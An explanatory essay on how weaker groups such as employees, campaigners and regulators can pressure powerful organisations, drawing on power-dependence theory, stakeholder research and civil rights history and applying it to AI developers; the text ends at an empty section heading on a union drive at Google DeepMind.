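# How weaker groups change the conduct of powerful organisations, and how well it works

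## Power as dependence, and four ways to shift it

Large organisations sometimes change what they do under pressure from people with far less money, expertise or legal authority. Employees win changes from employers, customers from manufacturers, and residents from the owner of a nearby plant. Sociologists, psychologists and management scholars have studied how this happens for more than sixty years. A low-power group is one that depends on an organisation, or lives with its effects, more than the organisation depends on it. Many people who want to influence AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are in this position.

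*Power-Dependence Relations*, by the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), argues that power is a property of a relation between two parties. Saying that X has power means nothing until we say over whom, since X may dominate Y while deferring to Z, and such relations often can't be arranged into a ranking. This differs from the everyday view, which treats power as something an organisation has in the way it has buildings and money. On that view, the side with more power should prevail, so it is puzzling when a large company gives way to a small group, unless the company made a mistake or was being kind.

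What gives one party power over another, on this view, is the other's need. B depends on A to the extent that B wants something A controls, and the dependence shrinks as B finds it easier to get the same thing elsewhere, counting what the alternative would cost. Emerson defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome, and equates it with B's dependence. Since the need usually runs both ways, every relation has two equations:

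Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Power of B over A = dependence of A on B

The difference between the two is A's power advantage. When the difference is zero, the parties are evenly matched, but each can still have a great deal of control over the other if they need each other badly, or hardly any if they are casual acquaintances.

Power in this sense is a potential, and it becomes visible only when A asks for something that B would rather not do. To measure it, researchers have to find a change in B's conduct that A's demand caused. This is hard outside a laboratory, because an organisation that changes its conduct after a campaign might have done so anyway. It is also hard to tell who could influence an organisation that nobody has challenged.

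### The four balancing operations

Suppose that A has the advantage. Two quantities fix the imbalance, B's dependence on A and A's dependence on B, and each of them varies with two things, how much the party wants what the other controls and how easily it could get it elsewhere. Two times two gives four changes that would narrow the gap, which Emerson calls balancing operations:

- Withdrawal: B comes to want less of what A controls.
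- New relations: B finds other sources for it.
- Giving status: A comes to want more of what B controls, typically recognition or prestige, which costs the giver little.
- Coalition: A loses its alternatives to B, because the people A might have turned to now act together with B.

Emerson illustrates the four ways with an example about children. A and B are each other's only playmates and take turns as equals. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A, but not B. A now needs B less, so Emerson expects A to start getting his way. B can lose interest in playing, make other friends, or flatter A into valuing his company more. He can also form a coalition with C, so that A must deal with them as a pair. This differs from making friends with C, which reduces A's power over B by giving B someone else to play with. A coalition works even if neither B nor C has found a substitute for A,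 because A can no longer turn to C when B refuses.

The distinction matters for anyone who wants an organisation to behave differently. Withdrawal and new relations reduce what A can extract from B, and they may give B the confidence to ask for something. But B's power over A is A's dependence on B, and only giving status and forming a coalition increase that dependence. A group that stops caring what an organisation does has restored balance in Emerson's sense, but it has given up on changing the organisation's behaviour.

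Emerson's own worked example supports this, though he uses it to explain why groups develop status hierarchies. Using hypothetical numbers, he treats a group of five as one party and each member as the other. He assumes that all five want the benefits of membership equally at the start, and that the members the group values most are also welcome elsewhere, so they depend on it least.

| Member | Group's dependence on member (never changes) | Member's dependence on group: at first | After giving status | After withdrawal | Group's power advantage: at first | After giving status | After withdrawal |
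|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

At first the group has a disadvantage of 4 relative to A, who can easily leave, and an advantage of 4 over E, who has nowhere else to go. The group therefore gives A and B status. As they come to value this status, which they cannot easily take elsewhere, their dependence rises to 5 and 4, and the group's disadvantage disappears. The group does not give D and E status. If turnover is low, they eventually care less about belonging and their dependence falls to 2 and 1, leaving every figure in the final column at zero.

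The members remain unequal despite the figures in that column. A member's power over the group equals the group's dependence on that member, which stays at 5 for A and 1 for E throughout. E has escaped the group's demands by giving up on the group, but has no more say than before. A has as much say as before, but the group's power over A has risen from 1 to 5. An employer that gives a sought-after critic a title and a platform may be increasing its power over the critic in the same way. This is one route to co-optation, the absorption of critics through roles that may or may not carry influence.

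Emerson also briefly lists results from two experiments, without giving the data. The weak formed coalitions to control the strong. Within a coalition, the least dependent member received the largest rewards, which suggests that an alliance has power relations of its own. Highly valued members conformed strongly only if other groups valued them too. He takes this as a sign that groups use special rewards to keep the people who could most easily leave.

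### Norms need people behind them

Emerson thought that coalition explained much more than unions and alliances. When members of a group all expect the same behaviour of one another, anyone who breaks the expectation faces the rest of them acting together. He saw a norm as the standing demand of such a coalition, and legitimate authority as power that others have agreed to support within limits and will oppose beyond them. A university dean, for example, can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the other lecturers back that demand. If the dean told the same lecturer to polish the dean's car, the other lecturers would side with their colleague against the dean.

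It follows that an appeal to a norm has little force of its own. Telling an organisation that it has broken a rule, or its own promise, reminds it of the people who would side against it. If there are no such people, or they do not care enough to act, the reminder has no effect. Emerson was writing about norms inside a group, so applying his theory to a company's promises to the public is an inference. He may also underrate conscience, since some managers keep promises that nobody would enforce. Those in charge can likewise invoke shared values to rally support against a challenger, and on Emerson's account this is the same process with different beneficiaries.

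### Why the weaker side often does nothing

Emerson argues that an unbalanced relation is unstable because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage, and the weaker party then suffers. The weaker party can relieve the discomfort without changing the relation by altering its own values until compliance hurts less. Emerson calls this cost reduction, and he finds it in children who absorb their parents' rules, members of low castes who come to accept a loss of freedom, and people who identify with an aggressor.

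An employee who objects when a manager halves the time for testing a product might look for allies or another job. It would be easier to decide, over some months, that the longer tests were never very informative. That may be true, which makes it hard for the employee to recognise the change of mind as cost reduction. Either way, the manager has as much power as before, and the employee is no better able to resist the next request. Emerson adds that cost reduction tends to deepen and stabilise relations, so an unequal arrangement can look increasingly harmonious without becoming more equal.

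A more immediate obstacle may be psychological. *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) proposed that power encourages people to pursue what they want because it brings rewards and freedom, while a lack of power encourages them to hold back because it brings threat, punishment and constraint. On this account, people with little power feel worse, watch for danger, attend closely to what others want, deliberate more and act less. If this is right, the people with the most reason to challenge an organisation are the least inclined to start.

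Some of the experimental support is shaky. Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003), in *From Power to Action*, reported that people who held power during a group exercise drew a card in simulated blackjack more often than people who held none, and that people primed to feel powerful were more likely to do something about an annoying fan. Priming, often by asking people to write about a time when they had power over someone, became a standard method, but it has not always worked. Burgmer and Englich (2012) found that it improved golf putting and darts by about 0.7 standard deviations. When Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) repeated the work with 603 participants in all, in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, they found an effect of 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. In their first experiment, the primed participants did not report feeling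 clearly more powerful than the others. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies, and in two of them the primes failed to change people's sense of power. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of retrieval moderates the effects of power*, offer a partial defence of the method, having found across four experiments that the effect weakened or reversed when people had difficulty recalling the episode.

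Golf putting is not central to the theory, and the broader evidence is more favourable. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by the management scholar Tyler Sabey, combined 1,712 effects from 813 independent samples with 269,534 participants and found the theory well supported overall. Power was more strongly linked to bold behaviour than powerlessness was to caution, and much of the effect occurred through emotion. *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), a summary from Sabey's own W. P. Carey School of Business, states that people without power report more fear, nervousness and distress, and tend to stay quiet.

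*Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024) pooled 154 Chinese and English papers and found a correlation of −0.24 between power and inhibited behaviour, a cluster made up of silence, withdrawal, compliance and slacking in groups. Power therefore accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation between people, and plenty of people with little power do speak. The paper also compared formal power, such as rank, with the feeling of being able to influence others. The feeling accounted for 89 per cent of the explained variation in bold behaviour and 66 per cent in inhibited behaviour. People who held formal power without feeling it were, if anything, more inhibited. By extension, a group that underrates how much an organisation needs it may never use the leverage it has.

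Most of this research covers the powerful better than the weak. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies and found that 257 had compared high power directly with low power, which does not show whether high or low power produced the difference. Only 71 compared low power with a neutral condition. The researchers then made that comparison themselves. Participants described a working relationship in which they had more power than the other person, less, or the same, and rated how likely they would be to speak first in three situations, such as a brainstorming meeting with that person. On a seven-point scale, those in equal relationships averaged 5.25 and those with less power 4.24. A preregistered repeat with a different pool of participants gave 5.13 and 4.50, a smaller but still moderate difference.

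These statements are about imagined meetings and come from people recruited online, who were not risking their jobs. Low power probably does make people more hesitant, though how much varies a lot between people and settings. An organisation that hears no objections therefore can't assume there are none. Schaerer and colleagues also found that people on both sides of an unequal relationship treated the other more as a means to an end than equals did, so having less power does not reliably make people more considerate.

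### Exit, voice and the choice of strategy

People who decide to act can leave or speak up. This choice is central to the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. Exit means leaving the organisation or no longer dealing with it, as when an employee resigns or a customer changes brands. Voice means trying to change the organisation by speaking up, from inside or outside. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and so gives them more reason to try voice, although voice may be much weaker once those who can leave easily have gone. In Emerson's terms, exit is feasible when people have good alternatives, and an organisation responds to voice when it depends on the speaker or on someone the speaker can influence.

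In 1999 the management scholar Jeff Frooman proposed that a group's choice among four strategies depends on whether the firm needs the group and whether the group needs the firm. A group can withhold something the firm needs, or keep supplying it with conditions attached, which Frooman calls a usage strategy. It can do either directly, with its own resources, or indirectly, through an ally whose resources the firm needs. Shoppers who boycotted the tuna company StarKist used a direct strategy by withholding their own custom. A campaign that persuades a bank to write environmental conditions into a firm's loan would be attaching conditions indirectly.

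| | Group does not depend on the firm | Group depends on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm depends on the group | Direct withholding | Direct conditional use |
| Firm does not depend on the group | Indirect withholding | Indirect conditional use |

If a firm can do without a group's resources, the group has no leverage of its own and must rely on someone else's. A group that depends on the firm, as workers or a supplier town do, would hurt itself by cutting the firm off, so it bargains over terms.

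In 2005 Hendry published interviews with 28 representatives of four environmental organisations: the Natural Resources Defense Council, Greenpeace, Environmental Defense and the Union of Concerned Scientists. All six propositions that Hendry had drawn from Frooman's model received some support, but Hendry judged the model too simple to describe the strategies and alliances in the interviews, and built another one. Frooman's later study, *Stakeholder Influence Strategies*, looked at demographic as well as structural determinants of the choice of strategy, so Frooman no longer relied on dependence alone to explain it.

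A two-party scheme seems least adequate for explaining alliances. Zietsma and Winn (2008) followed every party to one long conflict between a set of firms and their critics, and found that the critics built elaborate chains of influence, in which one organisation influences another that influences a third. The firms worked on the chains too, and both sides raised issues, suppressed them, positioned themselves and looked for solutions. The review essay *Introducing the politics of stakeholder influence* goes further and treats influence as a temporary outcome of action and reaction, which a map of who depends on whom cannot capture by itself.

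These findings are compatible with Emerson's theory, since he said that predicting which operation a party will use requires analysis of the particular case. They do suggest that dependence is a better guide to what a group could do than to what it will do. Hendry's interviewees came from four established organisations with professional staff, which may have a wider choice of tactics than most low-power groups. The interviews also covered how groups choose tactics, not whether those tactics worked.

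### Three groups facing AI developers

Some AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, work for the developers. They depend on their employer for a salary, often for shares, and for access to unreleased models and the computing power to study them. They could fairly easily get a similar salary at another laboratory, but access to a particular unreleased model is much harder to find elsewhere. The developer in turn depends on their skill. In Emerson's table, a researcher whom every competitor wants to hire is in A's position, while a junior colleague on a work visa may be close to E's. The developer therefore has the most reason to use status to bind the researchers with the most leverage.

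Safety researchers at universities, non-profit institutes and testing firms usually need a developer's permission to examine its models in depth, and some need its money. The developer can often choose among them. But it cannot produce by itself an independent judgement that others will believe, so these researchers have some power if customers or governments insist on one. They have much less if customers and governments accept any assessor who is friendly to the developer.

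Civil society here covers campaigning organisations, trade unions, professional and consumer associations, and the people they speak for. Many of them sell nothing to a developer and buy little from it, but by Emerson's definition they still depend on it, because they want it to change its conduct and only the developer can do that. Going elsewhere would not help, since a person who never uses a company's model may still lose work to it or suffer from its misuse. The developer hardly needs them. In Frooman's scheme, that leaves them with indirect strategies, through customers, investors, journalists, courts or legislators, unless they can organise enough of the developer's own users or staff to have something to withhold.

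Regulators are an unusual case because they may have the legal power to fine a developer or keep its product off the market, so a developer that wants to sell there depends heavily on them. But a regulator depends on the developer to learn what its models can do and how it tested them, and often for people who understand the answers. It also depends on a legislature for its budget and mandate, and the developer can lobby that legislature. So a regulator with strong legal powers can still be the weaker party when it meets the developer to discuss test results. The developer's safety researchers often have the knowledge the regulator lacks, but they depend on the developer for their jobs.

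## Choosing whom to press and what to ask for

Emerson's theory suggests that a group with a complaint about a powerful organisation should start from what the organisation needs, though groups tend to press whoever they can reach, sometimes the press office. The group lists what the organisation cannot do without, who supplies each item, and how quickly and cheaply the organisation could replace that supplier. It then works out who inside the organisation has the authority to grant the demand. A supplier's leverage is most useful when losing that supplier would hurt the person who decides.

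A group that supplies nothing on the list can repeat the exercise for each supplier, looking for one that needs something from the group or its supporters. Zietsma and Winn found that chains of influence arose in this way during a 24-year conflict in British Columbia over clearcutting, the felling of every tree on a large tract of land. Environmental groups blockaded the logging roads of MacMillan Bloedel, the province's largest forest company, and an executive recalled that the company could get an injunction and "stop them cold". The company needed nothing from the protesters, but a chain might run from them to the public, from the public to shops, and from shops to the firms that supply them. MacMillan Bloedel was the main target for about 15 years before it announced, in 1998, that it would phase out clearcutting.

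Campaigners can easily overlook who has authority, because the people willing to listen are often not the people who decide. In *Vacillators or Resisters?*, Turner and De Fazio describe a case from Northern Ireland in November 1968. Police officers in Derry argued that a civil rights march should go ahead along its full route. William Craig, the minister of home affairs, answered with letters from loyalist groups that threatened retaliation, then banned such marches in the city for a month. A senior officer later reminded him that the police had not advised a ban. Campaigners who had spent the autumn winning over the police would have persuaded people who could not stop the ban. At an AI developer, the head of a safety team might be able to publish a test result, but only the chief executive or the board could hold back an important model.

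### What a large developer needs

The table below applies the procedure to a large American developer in late 2026. The facts in its last column come from The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, a news report on statements that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, made on 30 November 2026. Several are claims or proposals by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has an interest in how people see the industry. The judgements about replacement are rough.

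| What the developer needs | Who supplies it | How replaceable the supplier is | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce researchers | Senior technical staff | Hard to replace quickly, perhaps less so as models do more research | Amodei urged Congress to bar developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days |
| Chips and power | Chip companies such as Nvidia, data-centre owners, electricity companies | Slow and expensive to replace | Congress was negotiating three bills on chip technology, including an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China |
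| Investors | Shareholders and lenders | Easy one at a time, hard all at once | Anthropic had listed its shares two weeks earlier, in the largest initial offering in history |
| Business customers | Firms that pay for access to models | Easy one at a time, hard all at once | Amodei said that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart |
| Government permission | Congress and federal agencies | Irreplaceable within the country | Amodei asked for the government to have the power to halt development temporarily |
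| Credible outside evaluation | Independent testing organisations | Easy, while customers and officials accept any tester | Amodei wanted legislation to place outside evaluators inside AI companies |

A supplier may have little reason to help a group put pressure on a developer, even if the developer depends on it. A developer needs chips at least as much as anything else in the table, but a company that earns its money selling them has little reason to help a group that wants development to slow down. Congress can interfere with chip sales, so a group interested in the chips row would do better to approach legislators.

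Government permission is potentially the strongest row, but it is weaker than it looks because a developer does not need permission from an authority that cannot yet refuse it. Amodei was asking for a power to halt development. According to the same report, Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely. A regulator or a campaigning organisation might therefore gain more by helping to create that power than by appealing to it.

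Because rival models are close in quality, a business customer can credibly threaten to leave, which adds to the pressure on a developer. For the same reason, a developer that holds a model back may lose customers who never threatened to leave.

It is uncertain how investors would react to caution. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10 per cent on the day Amodei announced that the company was delaying work on a new model. But the shares were recovering from a fall the week before, and Reuters had reported that the company was preparing an announcement about encryption. With these other possible causes, one day's trading can't show that shareholders welcome delays, though it doesn't suggest that they always punish them either.

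### Which claims managers notice

Managers cannot weigh a demand they have not noticed. Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, proposed that managers give a claim more priority as they see more of three attributes in the people making it:

- Power is the ability to get the firm to do something that it would not otherwise have done, through force, money or symbols such as prestige.
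- Legitimacy is a general perception that the claimant's actions are proper by the standards of the society around it.
- Urgency requires both that delay is unacceptable to the claimant and that the claim matters a great deal to the claimant.

Managers act on their perception of a group's attributes, which may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues mention shareholders of IBM, General Motors and three other American companies who lost patience in 1993 as their shares fell. These shareholders had all three attributes, but the top managers responded too little and lost their jobs.

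The three attributes give seven combinations. People with only one attribute get little attention. A lone picketer outside a chemical company has urgency, a charity that receives the company's donations has legitimacy, and a dismissed employee who could sue has power but has not yet used it. Claimants with two attributes come to expect a response. Those with power and legitimacy, such as large creditors, usually have a formal channel, like a seat on the board. Those with power and urgency but no legitimacy tend to use coercion, and Mitchell and colleagues call them dangerous.

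Many weaker groups have a legitimate and urgent claim but no power to enforce it. Mitchell and colleagues call these claimants dependent because they need someone else's power to get what they want. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, local residents had such a claim on Exxon but could not enforce it until the state government and the courts took it up. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the African National Congress began with urgency alone, then gained power through coercion, but this did not give it lasting priority with companies in South Africa. It made headway when it gave up coercion, gained legitimacy abroad and won the support of investors in multinational companies.

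A safety campaign can use the definition of urgency to decide what to ask of an AI developer. A warning about serious harm at some unknown time meets only half of that definition, because managers can put off their answer without visible consequence. A request that needs an answer before a particular model's release is harder to postpone.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrated their theory but tested none of its propositions. They acknowledge that they treated each attribute as present or absent when all three vary by degree. Managers may also give a claim close attention and then refuse it.

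### Concession cost and disruption cost

Whether managers grant a demand depends on what granting it would cost. In *The Calculus of Compromise*, Luders (2012) examined how local civil rights campaigns in the American South won concessions despite organised opposition and hostile white opinion. He argued that the targets compared two costs. Concession cost is what the target loses, or expects to lose, by granting the demand. Disruption cost is what it loses if the pressure goes on. A shop with a whites-only lunch counter lost trade while protesters occupied the seats, but it feared losing white customers if it served everyone.

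Turner and De Fazio set out the four types of response that Luders derived from the two costs:

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low disruption cost | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: refuses firmly |
| High disruption cost | Accommodator: grants the demand | Vacillator: moves between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

The conformer has little at stake either way and does what its neighbours do, so a group may win a concession from it with little pressure once others have made the same change. The vacillator's first offer can look like the start of an accommodation when it is an attempt to lower the disruption cost while avoiding the concession cost.

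*Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) provides the best statistical evidence on Southern businesses. It covers 334 cities. Black students and their supporters held sit-ins in 66 of them between 1 February and 14 April 1960, and 90 of the 334 had desegregated lunch counters by the end of 1961. Sit-ins might have occurred where segregation was already weakening, so Biggs and Andrews controlled for the strength of local civil rights organisations, white political opinion and economic conditions. With these controls, a sit-in still multiplied the odds of desegregation by almost five.

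Biggs and Andrews's results also support Luders on opposition. The odds of desegregation by the end of 1960 were about five-sixths lower where the county had a white racial organisation, which fits his argument that shops feared a boycott by white customers. That effect was smaller and statistically uncertain when they used a different list of desegregated cities. The results give less support to his claim that some kinds of business are much more vulnerable than others. The share of workers employed by large national corporations made no clear difference. The share employed in shops and restaurants mattered on only one of the two lists, and Biggs and Andrews found the size of that estimated effect implausible.

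Biggs and Andrews also caution that lunch counters were unusually vulnerable to pressure. They stood in busy shopping streets, and the shops already depended on black customers. Pressure should have less effect on an organisation that has little need of the protesters and their supporters. AI developers, for example, have little need of most civil society groups.

Managers have to estimate both costs, and they can get them badly wrong. Wright argues in *Southern Business and Public Accommodations* that desegregation turned out to be very good for Southern business. The national chains accepted it only after sit-ins and boycotts had caused long periods of heavy losses, and in most cases white customers then reacted much less badly than the chains had feared.

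Besides adding pressure, a weaker group can correct an organisation's exaggerated estimate of what a concession would cost. In Nashville, six stores desegregated their lunch counters at the same time, on a trial basis and without advance publicity, which let them discover the real cost while limiting the risk. Businesses may also have learned from experience elsewhere. Biggs and Andrews found that cities still segregated in August 1960 desegregated faster if they were near cities that had already done so, though this effect faded in 1961. They could not tell whether businesses were learning from those nearby cities or hoping to avoid protests of their own.

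Luders treated targets as rational, but Turner and De Fazio think he left out too much. The Northern Irish civil rights movement wanted fair allocation of public housing and votes for all adults in local elections, where the right to vote depended on paying local property taxes. Marches, television coverage and the British government put pressure on the unionist government in Belfast. In November 1968 it announced a plan to make housing allocation fairer, but on voting it only abolished the extra votes of companies. The campaign won much of what it wanted on housing and little on voting, as one would expect from a government that weighed its losses from conceding against its losses from resisting, if voting reform threatened unionist control more.

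Craig's case is harder to fit. He faced high costs on both sides and should have vacillated, yet he opposed the movement throughout and continued for years after losing his cabinet post. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the calculation should include ideological and emotional costs. It probably should, but adding them risks making the explanation circular, because any refusal can then count as proof of a hidden cost. A group can guard against this by writing down its cost estimates and the evidence for them before it hears the answer.

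### The same pressure on two demands

Suppose several business customers tell a developer that they won't renew their contracts unless it grants a demand. In this invented example, the contracts bring in $100 million of profit, and the managers think there is a 30 per cent chance that the customers will carry out the threat. The disruption cost is therefore $30 million.

The customers could ask the developer to publish the result of a safety test on its next model. Staff and legal work would cost $2 million. The managers see a 20 per cent chance of a bad result, which would lose them $40 million of business, so the expected loss is $8 million.

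Alternatively, the customers could ask for a six-week delay to the model. Idle staff and computers would cost $12 million. The model would have earned $60 million in those weeks. Half of that would arrive later and half would go to rivals. A rival would also have a 40 per cent chance of moving ahead and permanently taking customers worth $200 million, an expected loss of $80 million.

| $ million | Publish the test result | Delay six weeks while rivals carry on | Delay six weeks while rivals do the same |
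|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, legal work and idle computers | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Expected loss from a bad result | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sales that go to rivals | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Expected permanent loss of customers | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| **Concession cost** | **10** | **122** | **12** |
| **Disruption cost** | **30** | **30** | **30** |
| Likely answer | Yes | No | Yes |

The customers' threat is three times as large as it needs to be to win the publication, but only about a quarter of the size needed to win the delay. Nearly all of the difference comes from competition. If every rival also waited six weeks, the delay would cost about as much as the publication, and the same customers would win it.

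A group making the cheaper demand, that the developer publish its test result, should ask for a commitment before the test. At that point the developer faces an expected cost of $10 million and agrees. After the test, the managers will publish a good result, which will cost $2 million, but refuse to publish a bad one, which will cost $42 million. A group that waits until then will tend to receive only good news. The group should also expect a counter-offer on the delay. If each week of delay cost the same amount, about $20 million, the developer could offer one week and still be better off.

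No manager has real confidence in the figures in such a table, and a developer may overestimate the costs it fears as much as the Southern chains did. But competition is a real enough problem that executives raise it themselves. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" given how close the leading American companies are, according to The Business Times. Anthropic nevertheless chose to put off pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, after OpenAI had made delays of its own. A developer may accept a large concession cost if it expects carrying on to cost more, and a rival's delay lowers the concession cost.

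### Demands that fail however strong the pressure

Some demands fail because nobody can tell whether the organisation has met them. A developer can easily agree to "take safety seriously", and the group's supporters will then disagree about whether to keep campaigning. Something similar happened in Northern Ireland when the government's November plan abolished the company vote, which let the government claim to support voter equality without granting votes for all. The movement split over the plan, with moderate groups calling a truce while a more radical student group planned another march. A usable demand on a developer would name the test, the model version, the details to publish, the date and the person who will check.

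Even a precise demand needs a measure that matches the group's aim. In 1963 the US Justice Department counted 204 cities that had desegregated at least one lunch counter. A city could meet that standard while every other counter stayed closed to black customers. An opponent can also reduce the value of what the group asks for. Craig proposed moving the more important work of local councils to the government in Belfast, leaving them tasks such as street lighting and refuse collection, which would have made votes for all in council elections matter much less. Similarly, a developer could agree to publish every result of a particular test and later move its serious testing elsewhere.

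A target may also lack the authority to agree to a demand. In Albany, Georgia, some businesses tried to give in to the civil rights movement, but the city commission stopped them. In British Columbia, the law required clearcutting when the protests began, and the provincial government owned 95 per cent of the forest land, so a campaign aimed only at the companies would have missed the government's role. Organisations have a motive to claim that a decision belongs to someone else, so a group should check who signed the last similar decision before it accepts that claim.

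The remaining error is to ask one organisation for a change it could safely make only if its competitors made it too. Managers of the Woolworths and Kress stores in Austin would not desegregate unless locally owned shops joined them, because they feared being singled out as "Yankee Merchants". More pressure on Woolworths alone would not have removed that fear. The six stores in Nashville avoided this problem by desegregating together, and in Durham, North Carolina, nine establishments desegregated under pressure from local business and political leaders. Elsewhere, too, a formal committee usually negotiated a plan for several businesses at once.

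For AI developers, a law could serve the same purpose as such a committee. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would bind every American developer and so remove much of the disadvantage of waiting, though it would not bind developers in other countries. Meanwhile, a group can ask a single developer for something the developer can grant alone, such as public support for a named bill or a promise to delay a model if named rivals do the same. Each requires little of the developer at first, which is also a reason not to mistake either for the delay itself. Wright found that as local settlements spread across the South, many of the chains that had resisted them became less opposed to a federal desegregation law.

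## Organising people who share the concern

A group that knows whom to press and what to ask for still needs enough people to apply the pressure. People often don't join even when they support the demand.

### Free riding

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share a concern often fail to act together because the benefits of a successful campaign usually go to everyone, including those who did nothing. If a company restores a safety test after some of its staff complain, the employees who kept quiet are safer too. Each employee can therefore leave the complaining to others, which economists call free riding.

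Suppose that 1,000 employees want a change worth £2,000 to each of them. Joining the campaign costs each person £100 in time and risk, and raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. Each person's expected gain from joining is only £2, so a self-interested employee stays out, even though the expected gain to the whole workforce is £2,000. In a team of ten where each person who joins raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, that person's expected gain is £200, so everyone has a reason to take part.

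Olson thought large groups would organise only if someone compelled their members to contribute or offered them selective incentives, which are benefits that go only to contributors. Many trade unions, for example, give their members legal help with problems at work. Employees who wanted to challenge an AI developer could similarly set up a fund to pay the legal costs of anyone who signs.

Taken literally, Olson's theory predicts less protest than there is. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 600 Google employees had signed an open letter against letting the US Department of Defense use the company's Gemini models on classified networks. No single signature could have made much difference, and most of the people the signatories hoped to protect did not work at Google. Olson thought his theory suited economic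 interest groups better than philanthropic ones. The theory does help explain why far more people sign letters than run campaigns, which require much more of each participant.

### Thresholds and conditional pledges

Some people will act only if others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. His main example was a riot, but the reasoning applies equally to a protest outside an office.

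Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins. The person with a threshold of 0 starts alone, then the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting. If the person whose threshold was 1 needed to see two others instead, nobody would join the first person, who would remain the only protester.

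The two workforces have 99 of their 100 people in common, though an outsider might conclude that the first was angry and the second content. Granovetter also tried bell-shaped distributions of thresholds with an average of 25. When the thresholds lay close to the average, about six people at most took part. With slightly more spread, at a standard deviation of just over 12, nearly all 100 did. The average threshold was still 25, but there were now just enough people willing to go early.

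The model assumes that people can see how many others have acted. In a large company they mostly see their own team, so a few early protesters scattered across ten offices may influence nobody.

A pledge that takes effect only at a set number of signatures removes the need for anyone to go first. Someone with a threshold of 49 can sign a pledge set at 50, because it commits them only if 49 others act too. A pledge set at a given number works if at least that many people have thresholds below it. In the crowd whose protest stopped at one person, this gives:

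| Signatures needed | People willing to sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Lapses |
| 3 | 3 | Takes effect |
| 50 | 50 | Takes effect |
| 100 | 100 | Takes effect |

A pledge set at any number from 3 to 100 would have saved the protest. Even at 3, everyone would eventually have joined, because three protesters are enough for the person with a threshold of 3, and the rest follow. But a pledge can also be set too high. If the ten most reluctant people would never join, a pledge set at 91 would lapse and the 90 willing people would do nothing, although a pledge set at 90 would have succeeded.

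Organisers can reduce this risk by asking people privately how many colleagues they would want acting with them, and then choosing a number that leaves a margin. They should also keep the names secret until enough people have signed, because if the pledge lapses, a public list will have exposed everyone on it for no gain.

People can still free ride. If 200 people seem likely to sign a pledge that takes effect at 50 signatures, each of them can leave it to the others. A higher threshold makes each signature matter more, but it also makes the pledge more likely to fail.

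Expecting a large turnout can even make people less likely to protest. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (*Protests as Strategic Games*, 2019) told some university students how many of their fellow students planned to join a 2016 democracy march in Hong Kong. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to attend, which suggests free riding and is the opposite of what threshold models predict. Staff protests may work differently, because an employer can't easily dismiss 500 researchers and each extra participant makes the others safer. Thresholds may therefore matter more inside a company than on a march, but the Hong Kong experiment didn't test this.

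### Who takes part

Neither model explains why one person is willing to act and another is not. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) combined earlier research into the social identity model of collective action. In this model, people are more likely to act if they feel that their group suffers an injustice, believe that it can change things by acting together (efficacy), and identify with it. Identification also has an indirect effect, because people who identify strongly with a group tend to feel its injustices more and have more faith in what it can do.

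Their meta-analysis covered 182 effects. The correlation with collective action was about 0.35 for injustice, 0.34 for efficacy and 0.38 for identity, so each accounts for roughly 12 to 14 per cent of the variation between people. These shares overlap, so they can't be added up. Feeling angry about an injustice predicted action better than judging that one existed, and identifying with a movement predicted it better than belonging to a social category. In 2021 Agostini and van Zomeren published a much larger meta-analysis, with about 400 samples and more than 120,000 participants. They added moral conviction as a fourth motive and found that all four were associated with more collective action.

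Much of this research measures what people say they intend to do, and the links with behaviour tend to be weaker. Most of it is also correlational, and taking part in a protest may strengthen identification with the group as well as result from it.

Support for a demonstration, and even the intention to attend, can be a poor guide to turnout. Klandermans and Oegema (1987) surveyed residents of a Dutch town before and after a 1983 demonstration in The Hague against cruise missiles. About three-quarters supported its aims, one in ten intended to go, and one in 25 went. The survey was small, so the last figure is rough. An organiser who expected every sympathiser to attend would have overestimated turnout almost twentyfold. Most of the sympathisers who stayed away had never intended to go, and an invitation from a colleague might have made the most difference to them.

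### The union drive at Google DeepMind

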